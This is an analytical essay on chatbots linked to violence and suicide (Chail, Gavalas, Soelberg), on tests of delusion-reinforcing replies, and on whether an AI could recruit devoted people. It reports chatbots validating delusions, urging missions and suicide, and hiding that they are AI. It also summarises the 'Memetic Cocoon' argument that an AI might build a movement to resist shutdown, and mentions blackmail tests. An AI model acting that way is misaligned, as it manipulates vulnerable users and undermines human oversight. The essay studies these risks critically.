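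Sarai also told him that his purpose was to live and that it wanted to prevent his death. Chail later told the police that he had remembered this while hiding in the grounds and had given himself up because of it. Hilliard accepted that Chail had abandoned the plan for this reason. The same chatbot seems to have both encouraged the attack and helped to stop it. A program that supports whatever a user proposes but objects when he talks of dying would do both.

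The psychiatrists disagreed more about Chail's illness than about the chatbot's effect on him. Dr Brown, who was treating him, thought he was lonely, depressed and suicidal, which made him particularly vulnerable to the chatbot's apparent encouragement. Professor Blackwood, the prosecution's expert, did not think Chail had been psychotic, but agreed that the chatbot's supportive replies might have strengthened his intentions.

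Hilliard concluded that Chail was psychotic by Christmas Day and that the psychosis had begun no earlier than September. Chail had formed the idea of killing the Queen earlier, while he was well. One of his delusions, according to the judge, was that he could reach an angel through the chatbot. Chail had experienced a female figure since childhood and came to believe that she and Sarai were the same. Hilliard sentenced him to nine years in custody, starting in a secure hospital.

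The plan was already months old, so three weeks of conversation cannot have caused it. The conversations may have affected whether he went through with it, and the judge's conclusions leave that open.

### The complaint against Google

In a lawsuit against Google and its parent company, Alphabet, the father of Jonathan Gavalas makes a much stronger claim, that a chatbot invented the plan. Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Florida, killed himself on 2 October 2025, and his father sued on 4 March 2026. Almost everything publicly known about Gavalas's conversations with the chatbot comes from the complaint, and no court has yet established any of it.

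According to the complaint, as reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit alleges Google chatbot was behind a user's delusions and death*, Gavalas began using Google's chatbot, Gemini, in August 2025 for writing, shopping and travel plans. After he switched to a more advanced model, Gemini allegedly began to talk as though they were a couple in love. Bloomberg Government's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide* reports that the family links the change to his use of Gemini Live, the voice version. Gemini allegedly claimed to be a conscious superintelligence and told him that he had been chosen to free it from "digital captivity". He allegedly asked whether this was role play, and it said no.

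Gemini then allegedly sent him on armed "missions" near Miami International Airport. AI Law Wiki's *Gavalas v Google LLC* gives the dates as 29 September to 1 October. On one mission, the complaint alleges, he went to the cargo area with knives and tactical gear to intercept a truck supposedly carrying a humanoid robot. He was allegedly meant to destroy the truck and leave no witnesses. No truck came, and he attacked nobody.

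The complaint also alleges that Gemini called Gavalas's father a foreign intelligence asset and made Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, a target. Legal Newsline reports that after further missions failed, Gemini allegedly urged Gavalas to kill himself so that they could be together, and kept urging him when he said he was afraid of dying.

Google replied that it designed Gemini not to encourage violence or self-harm, and that Gemini had told Gavalas it was an AI and had referred him to a crisis line many times. This is compatible with the complaint, because a chatbot can give out a crisis number and then return to the story. The persona in the complaint claims to be a captive AI, so a reminder that it was an AI would not have contradicted the story. Chail once asked Sarai whether it loved him only because of its programming, and it answered that it was a robot "through and through".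 The next day it told him that their love was real, and he went on believing that they would meet after death.

The complaint alleges that the account set off 38 flags for sensitive queries and that nobody stepped in, according to AI Law Wiki. If so, Google's software detected a possible problem, but the flags don't show that an employee read the conversation. A full transcript might show who first brought up the robot or the airport. Legal Newsline describes Gemini's claims to be sentient as a response to Gavalas's prompts, which could mean that he asked for a story or only that Gemini was replying to his messages. The family wants the court to stop Gemini from presenting itself as sentient, trapped or in need of such missions, regardless of how those claims began.

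By April 2026 Google had not filed an answer or a motion, and the judge had scheduled a first case conference for 2 June. Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025) reports that in a similar case, a federal judge in Florida allowed most claims against Character.AI over a teenager's death to proceed. At that stage a judge assumes the allegations are true and decides only whether they would amount to a legal wrong. Google and Character.AI agreed in January 2026 to settle several such suits, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had caused the death.

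### Deaths in Connecticut and Florida

On 5 August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former technology manager, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself at their home in Greenwich, Connecticut. NDTV's *Google Gemini 'Coached' Florida Man Into Suicide*, which also recounts this case, mentions Soelberg's history of mental instability. Soelberg had spent months talking to ChatGPT, which he called Bobby. He suspected his mother was spying on him and trying to poison him. ChatGPT told him his fears were justified and suggested ways to test whether she was a spy. He also looked for hidden symbols in a Chinese food receipt, and ChatGPT found references to his mother and a demon.

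Adams's heirs are suing OpenAI and its business partner Microsoft. According to Fortune (2026), they allege that ChatGPT intensified Soelberg's delusions and helped direct them at his mother. The published exchanges support the claim that it intensified his delusions well, but they come largely from videos Soelberg posted himself, and he had reason to choose replies that agreed with him. In those exchanges, he and ChatGPT do not discuss killing his mother.

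Alexander Taylor, a 35-year-old in Florida with diagnoses of bipolar disorder and schizophrenia, became attached to a ChatGPT persona he called Juliet. In April 2025, according to *The New York Times*, he came to believe that OpenAI had killed her, and he threatened revenge on its executives. He punched his father in an argument about the AI. When the police arrived, he ran at them with a knife, and they shot him dead. Taylor was seriously ill, and his anger was about losing the persona, so his case resembles the grief of GPT-4o's users more than obedience to a chatbot.

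In December 2025 federal prosecutors in Pittsburgh charged a podcaster, Brett Dadig, with stalking and threatening more than ten women. According to the indictment, he described ChatGPT as his "best friend" and claimed that it had encouraged him to continue the podcast because his critics were good for it. If his account is accurate, ChatGPT was commenting on how to build an audience and may have had little information about what he was doing to the women.

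### The account OpenAI banned before Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She went on to kill six people at the local secondary school, and then herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 because of what she had written about gun violence.

*The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI employees had debated whether to tell the police. The company confirmed the ban and said it had not contacted the police at the time because it saw no credible and imminent plan. It said it had approached them after the shooting. It later found that she had opened a second account.

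The ban shows that a provider can spot a dangerous user months before an attack, but not that ChatGPT encouraged her, because OpenAI acted on what she had written. A warning may not have prevented the killings, since the police already knew the household and had returned guns they once took from it. A lower threshold for reporting would flag more people like her, but most of those flagged would be writing fiction or venting anger. Banning the account without telling anyone avoided that problem, but it only led her to use another account.

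### Testing the models

Researchers can't ethically try to provoke an attack, so they test what chatbots reply. In March 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaigning organisation, published a test of ten popular chatbots carried out with CNN. Testers posed as troubled teenagers and worked up to questions whose answers would help someone plan a shooting, a bombing or an assassination. Eight of the ten usually gave some help. Only Claude reliably tried to talk the user out of violence, and a persona on Character.AI sometimes encouraged it outright. Several companies said they had since changed their models.

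In most of these failures, the chatbot answered a request it should have refused. Answering a practical question for someone who has already decided to attack is dangerous, but it does not change that person's mind. Character.AI's encouragement is closer to what Gavalas's father alleges.

*The Psychogenic Machine* (2025), by Joshua Au Yeung and colleagues, tested eight models in 16 scripted conversations of 12 turns each, in which the user's delusional beliefs became steadily stranger and led towards something harmful. Graders scored each reply from 0 to 2 for how far it confirmed the delusion, and the average was 0.91. The average for enabling harm, on a similar scale, was 0.69. In 51 of the 128 conversations, the model never suggested getting help or otherwise intervened. Models did worse when the user only hinted at the harmful plan. Replies that confirmed the delusion also tended to enable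 harm, with a correlation of 0.77 between the two scores.

There is some evidence that newer models do better. In October 2025 OpenAI said that a revised GPT-5 responded as the company wanted in 92 per cent of a set of difficult conversations about psychosis and mania, compared with 27 per cent for the previous version. Clinicians found that it gave 39 per cent fewer undesirable answers than the older GPT-4o in difficult mental health conversations. OpenAI wrote the standard, chose the conversations and published the results, so the size of the improvement calls for some caution. Some improvement is plausible, because the company had been under heavy pressure to fix this problem.

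All these tests are short compared with Chail's 5,000 messages. *Technological folie à deux* points out that real conversations can last for days, which gives a model more opportunity to adapt to the user and behave in ways no tester saw.

### How a loop could turn suspicion into certainty

The paper takes its name from a psychiatric term for two people who share a delusion and strengthen it in each other. It first explains that companies adjust a chatbot's behaviour by having people rate its answers. People prefer answers that support what they already think, so the chatbot learns to agree.

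Suppose a user tells a chatbot that a relative has been acting suspiciously, and the chatbot replies fluently and confidently that the suspicion is reasonable. The user takes this as a second opinion and comes back with a firmer belief. Because a chatbot's replies depend on everything earlier in the conversation, the next reply starts from that firmer belief. If the user has meanwhile stopped seeing people who might disagree, nothing interrupts the process. People with psychosis may be at greater risk because they tend to reach confident conclusions from little evidence.

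To test the idea, the researchers had copies of GPT-4o-mini play both the user and the chatbot. The simulated users had different levels of paranoia and discussed an awkward event at work for ten turns. Across 300 conversations, paranoia on each side increased paranoia on the other. But the researchers had given the chatbot one of six characters to play, and some of those were meant to reinforce paranoia. The simulation shows that the loop can continue once it has started, but it gives little evidence of how often an ordinary chatbot would start it or how a person would respond.

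Soelberg's published exchanges fit this account closely, since he supplied the suspicion and ChatGPT repeated it with more confidence. Chail's fit less well, because his aim was fixed before he started talking to Sarai. The loop might explain how the story in the Gavalas complaint became so extreme. But according to the complaint, Gemini told Gavalas to look for a robot in a truck, and if he did not introduce those details himself, Gemini was adding new material as well as agreeing with him.

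The paper also stresses the user's emotional relationship with the chatbot, which features in most of these cases, but there is little evidence that this relationship is what makes people believe a chatbot. The paper cites a study in which people's belief in a chatbot's intelligence predicted changes in their answers to general knowledge questions better than their belief in its consciousness did. General knowledge is very different from paranoia, but Soelberg may have trusted Bobby more because it seemed clever than because of their friendship.

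### Did the chatbots cause it?

Axios' *Judges may shape AI safety before Congress does* (2026) describes a wave of lawsuits that blame chatbots for violent acts. The number of suits is not good evidence that chatbots cause violence. According to Fortune, the lawyer Jay Edelson represents the Gavalas family, Adams's heirs and the parents of Adam Raine, so the complaints may resemble each other partly because of how his firm builds a case.

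Illness may come before heavy chatbot use. A person who is losing touch with reality may sleep less, avoid other people and talk to a chatbot for hours, in which case heavy use is partly a symptom. Chail also heard voices in radio static and told a horse in a field what he was planning, and no one would hold the radio's maker responsible. But the chatbot, unlike the radio or the horse, told him that he was right.

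The size of the user base is a bigger problem. Suppose that one in 100,000 of ChatGPT's roughly 700 million weekly users killed somebody each year, which is well below the worldwide homicide rate. ChatGPT users would then commit about 7,000 killings a year even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone. Some of those killers would have talked to it about their victims, and some would have received sympathetic answers. One would therefore expect to find a handful of terrible transcripts whether or not chatbots make violence more likely.

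The same arithmetic does not show that chatbots are harmless. A few hundred extra killings a year worldwide would be disastrous but would not show up in crime statistics. Police and families do not usually publish a killer's chats, so the known cases could be a small share of the total. Chatbots may also prevent some violence. Chail's surrender is one possible example, but most such cases probably go unreported because people have little reason to publicize an attack they were talked out of.

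*Technological folie à deux* proposes a central register where users, teachers and therapists could report harm, modelled on Britain's scheme for reporting the side effects of medicines. The register would reveal more cases, but it would not count people who had similar conversations and came to no harm. Changes to the models would better test whether chatbots contribute to harm. For example, OpenAI released a flattering update to GPT-4o and withdrew it within days, on dates that users did not choose. The company could compare how often users wrote about acting on a delusion just before, during and just after the update. An increase that disappeared with the update would be hard to explain by illness alone. A few days may be too short for this comparison, but OpenAI has replaced its models many times since.

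A court deciding one person's case can examine the order of events, as Hilliard did, without knowing how often such cases occur. The transcripts might show that Gavalas began the conversations with no interest in weapons or airports, and that each step towards Miami followed an instruction from the chatbot. That would be strong evidence about his case, but the risk to users in general would still be unknown.

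### Orders inside a story

If the complaint is accurate, Gavalas came closer than any other known user to obeying an AI persona as a follower obeys a charismatic leader. The persona asked him to do dangerous things for its sake, and he set out to do them. Its instructions were also specific, and the experiments on obedience at a distance suggest that this matters more than the leader's physical presence.

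The chatbot's alleged missions for Gavalas differed from a human leader's orders in their purpose. The Guardian's Office infiltrated real tax offices and used the stolen papers to choose its next target, and Sheela's group wanted to win an election. In the Gavalas case there was no truck or robot, and no one has shown that anybody would have gained anything if he had found them. When a mission failed, the chatbot allegedly produced another. The Guardian's Office would have lost time and agents if an operation failed, but the chatbot's story could continue whether or not a mission succeeded.

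Chail and Soelberg chose their own targets. Their chatbots acted more like Kershaw's enabler, giving approval instead of orders. But Hitler wanted the general result his officials were working towards, while there is no sign that Sarai had the Queen's death as a goal. It encouraged Chail to live in much the same tone as it had encouraged his plan.

Having no purpose does not make such a story safer for other people, and the workers at the cargo hub were real. Leaders with a long campaign to protect often hold their followers back, as the Guardian's Office did when it warned its staff about new laws against bugging. An improvised story has no such campaign, so nothing in it would lead the chatbot to call anything off.

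People in this condition are of little use to anyone with a plan, including an AI system, because they are unpredictable and easy to notice. Chail told a stranger's horse about the assassination he planned and, four minutes before he surrendered, sent his sister and about thirty other people a video announcing it.

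## Could an AI system plan to use devoted people?

Sheela's circle and the Guardian's Office pursued the same aims for months or years, and they chose, instructed and checked the people who worked for them. To do the same, an AI system would need an aim that outlasts any one conversation and a memory of what each person has said and done. It would have to pick suitable users and persuade them to take on tasks that require sacrifice. If it worked through many users, its instances (separately running copies of the model) would have to coordinate. It would also need a way to check that people had carried out their tasks.

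### An AI that manages a shop

An AI-run gift shop in San Francisco offers some evidence about AI systems' aims, memory and choice of people. In 2026 Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents, gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and a credit card to run the shop and manage its two human employees, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). Luna runs on Anthropic's Claude.

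Luna's makers gave it a lasting aim, to run a profitable shop, and a company could also give an AI companion a lasting aim. Luna's case does not show that a model would form an aim its makers would reject. In the blackmail tests, models acted against the people in charge of them, but researchers had built the conflict into a single short scenario.

A hidden long-term aim would also be hard to test for, because models now more often tell tests apart from real use (second International AI Safety Report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

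Luna's memory has been unreliable. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that in August Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after a reminder of the policy it had written and forgotten. An AI that forgot its instructions to followers would soon confuse them. Stored notes can prevent much of this forgetting, and ChatGPT can already draw on a user's past conversations, so memory is probably one of the easier requirements to meet.

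Luna also chose its own staff. It posted job advertisements within five minutes of starting, interviewed people by phone and offered jobs to about half of them, according to *AI hiring humans?* in The Indian Express. It rejected applicants with degrees in computer science and physics because they had no retail experience. Loyalty is harder to check on a CV than retail experience. An AI companion would have better evidence of it, since it may have months of a user's conversations, but it could choose only among people who already talk to it.

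### AI against expert persuaders

The strongest evidence on persuasion comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, which first appeared in June 2026. In four experiments, the researchers randomly assigned 6,923 people to chat by text with a human or an AI, without telling them which.

In the first three experiments, people rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted about it for around 14 minutes and rated it again. A control group talked to ChatGPT about something non-political. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved people's ratings compared with the control group, and how much further the AI moved them.

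| Human persuaders | Number | Effect in points | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters had several advantages. Four were world champions, and as a group they chose the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation. The coaching let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place.

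The AI's advantage seems to have come from speed and volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and pace, it only tied with the coached debaters. Conversations with more factual claims were more persuasive, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones. None of this depended on knowing the person well, which one would expect to be an AI companion's advantage.

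In the fourth experiment, each participant received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence, a difference of 14.7 pence (95 per cent confidence interval 11.3 to 18.1).

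In September 2026 the researchers offered participants another £1. About four and a half months after the original chats, they could no longer detect an effect from either the canvassers or the AI. After five to ten months, the AI's effect on political attitudes had also shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9.

### From a donation to a crime

The £1 was a bonus from the researchers, so someone who gave it all away was no poorer than before the study. Giving to a children's charity is also legal, takes seconds and requires no lying. An employee who steals files for an AI persona has to set aside moral objections, deceive colleagues and persist through days or weeks of doubt, while risking a job and possibly prison. An extra 14.7 pence in donations is almost no evidence of how many people would do that.

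In an earlier study, *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested acts that required a little more of people. They had AI models ask people in Britain to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. A conversation of about seven minutes increased signing by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The researchers also asked people to click a screen up to 100 times to raise money for the cause. The conversation added only 2.3 clicks on average, and that effect was no longer statistically significant when they left out one of the eight petitions.

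Across 15 combinations of model and conversation style, the effect on people's support for a petition had almost no correlation (0.05) with the effect on whether they signed it. The models mostly changed the attitudes of people who did not support the cause, but got signatures mostly from people who already did. If this holds for larger requests, an AI trying to get people to act would do better to mobilise those who are already devoted than to convert strangers.

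A companion might be more persuasive than either study suggests. The persuaders in the June study were strangers, and Hackenburg and colleagues point out that messages within existing relationships can be unusually effective. A companion could also break a risky act into small steps. In the petition study, getting people to agree to gradually larger requests was one of the better strategies, though the strategies differed little in effectiveness. Neither study tested whether a series of small requests could lead someone to commit a crime or risk a career.

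### Coordination and proof

AI agents can coordinate when they have a way to communicate. According to the research organisation METR, hundreds of OpenAI's agents did so in July 2026 in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Personas talking to different users normally have no direct way to communicate. Users can carry messages between them, as some Spiralists did, but the personas would need a more reliable method to prepare for a later AI to take over, as in Lopez's "foe" reading.

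The best evidence on how tasks are checked comes from RentAHuman, a website launched in February 2026 so that AI agents could hire people for physical work. For *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026), human coders examined 779 listings from the end of May, all but one from RentAHuman. About 37 per cent called for a photograph as proof, 31 per cent for proof of the worker's identity, 19 per cent for repeated checks and only 11 per cent for proof of location. The study covered only the listings, so it cannot show whether workers cheated or whether anybody noticed.

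An AI system that directed crimes would have to choose between checking on its followers and protecting them. Asking for a photograph as proof is harmless when the task is delivering a parcel, but a photograph taken during a burglary is evidence of the crime. The Guardian's Office's own records were evidence in the same way.

### The "Memetic Cocoon" argument

A 2025 essay, *The Memetic Cocoon Threat Model*, argues that a misaligned AI system might have good reason to seek devoted people anyway. ("Memetic" refers to ideas that spread from person to person.) The argument has six steps:

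1. AI may spend a long time at a stage where it can shape beliefs on a large scale but cannot safely seize physical infrastructure.
2. At this stage, the most capable system can run only in a few large data centres, so people can shut it down.
3. People who can shut the system down are an obstacle to its aims.
4. Trying to take physical control is a mistake unless success is certain, because a failed attempt would lead its owners or a government to shut it down.
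5. Building support is safer. The mass ideologies of the past few centuries show that people can be won over in large numbers, and words and images are cheap to produce.
6. The system can proceed gradually, telling different people different stories and always choosing a step that adds support at little risk.

The system would therefore build a movement first and try to take physical power later. According to the essay, only some of the supporters would be true believers. Others would treat AI spirituality as a metaphor for a prosperous partnership between people and machines, and some would join because they thought the AI would win.

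Most of these followers would not have to break the law. They would only need to make shutting the system down unpopular, a much smaller demand on each person than Gerald Wolfe's burglaries. They could do this openly, and supporters who did not know the system's real aim could not reveal it.

The author calls the argument very uncertain and says it depends on two conditions. One is that AI systems take a long time to get from persuading the public to improving themselves or seizing infrastructure. If they got there quickly, they would not need a movement. The author thinks there is a real gap between these abilities, because some human leaders have won over whole nations without being able to hack computers, but does not know how quickly AI will get from one to the other.

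The other condition is a single dominant system, or something close to it. The author credits Vladimir Nesov with the objection that if many groups could build an AI capable of taking over, at least one of those systems would probably try a quicker method than mass persuasion, if one existed. The author replies that the technical limits that slow progress would also confine the strongest systems to the most powerful data centres. That doesn't answer the objection, because several rival companies own such data centres. The author gave the world 2 out of 10 for having a single dominant system, and gave AI 3 out of 10 each for long-term planning and influence, but describes these scores as highly subjective.

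The step about ideologies is also weak because people remember the movements that succeeded. Many would-be prophets and party founders attracted almost nobody, so history shows that mass persuasion is possible, but not that a capable persuader can rely on it. The campaign to save GPT-4o, which had no known plan behind it, had thousands of willing supporters, but OpenAI still retired the model.

### Hiring, deceiving or hacking instead

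The main opposing view is that an AI system could get things done more easily without making people devoted to it. It could pay people, deceive them or do the work through computers. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that AI agents could commit physical crimes through workers hired online. Such workers would not need to believe in anything. They would not even need to know the purpose of the job, which the poisoner's driver in The Dalles did not know.

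Some evidence from 2026 suggests that people will accept such work. RentAHuman advertises more than 787,000 profiles, though a profile is not necessarily an active worker. One listing offered €9 to anyone who would walk slowly in circles in front of Porto City Hall for ten minutes and film it. *Hire a human* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) reports that someone did, although the listing gave no reason for the task.

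It is much less clear how often an AI does the hiring. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected 303 listings in February and found that 99 came through software connections instead of the ordinary website. The median pay was $25 per worker, and some listings asked for help with fraud or impersonation. But a person can use the same connections, so the study could not prove that an AI acted alone in any of these cases.

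Of the 779 May listings, 72 were labelled as having an agent or bot as the client, and 676 as having a human client. These labels are unreliable. In February the site labelled 300 of the 303 listings as human, including all 99 that came through software. RentAHuman's founder, Alexander Liteplo, told Pérez Colomé that humans who run or use agents post most of the listings. If so, people mainly use the site to hire other people, sometimes with an AI's help.

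Luna is a clearer case of an AI hiring people, but it had a lot of help from Andon Labs, which signed the lease and got the permits. According to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, which cites Bloomberg, the company is also the legal employer and handles personnel matters, and the shop had lost about $13,000. Luna did not always tell applicants that it was an AI. It explained to one applicant that it had no face only after the applicant remarked that its camera was off.

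Paying someone $25 for a simple legal errand is easier than spending months on a relationship that may not produce an obedient user. For other tasks, an AI may not need a person at all. Wolfe had to photocopy files in an office at night, but most offices now keep such files on computers, and an AI agent could steal them without sending anyone into the building.

Devotion could still be worth cultivating when a job is obviously illegal, or when the person who does it has to keep quiet for years. It could also help an AI with no money. Luna's makers gave it $100,000, but a system acting against its makers' wishes would need another source. This is speculation, but a single wealthy, devoted user could pay for everything and sign the contracts, while hired strangers did most of the work.

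### Influence without a plan

Companies can also produce chatbots that hold on to their users without anyone, human or machine, planning it. Suppose a company tests two versions of a companion, and one says it feels hurt when the user wants to leave. If people return to that version more often, and the company trains its next model on whatever brought them back, the new model will probably act hurt too. After many rounds, the company would have a persona that is very good at keeping people attached.

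Knox and colleagues list this kind of training as a possible cause of harmful traits in companions, including clinginess and a tendency to make users feel protective. They mention XiaoIce, a popular companion chatbot whose developers explicitly optimised it for engagement. They call their proposed causal links speculative.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the much broader argument that people could lose control of their societies without any coordinated attempt by AI systems to take power. It argues that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because they depend on people's work. As AI replaces people in more roles, including as companions, institutions would have less reason to look after them. This argument would not explain why one user commits a crime for a chatbot, but it means that the lack of a plan is only partly reassuring.

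Requests that reduce engagement would suggest a plan rather than training that selects for engagement. A persona selected to keep users should rarely tell someone to talk to it less, or to take a demanding data-centre job that leaves no time for it. A system with a plan might do either if it served the plan. The missions described in the Gavalas complaint kept him talking to Gemini, so selection for engagement explains them at least as well as a plan does.

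Researchers could also test a model with simulated users who are equally attached to it but have different jobs. Training for engagement gives the model little reason to treat a florist differently from someone who guards a data centre. If it consistently asked the guard about security and never asked the florist, that would suggest a plan. Finding no difference would be weaker evidence that it had no plan, because the model might have recognised the test.

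A company could retrain the model without rewarding engagement and see whether the clinging stops. If it stops, the reward was probably the cause. If it continues, the model may have an aim of its own, or it may have learned the behavior from the many clinging lovers depicted in its training data.
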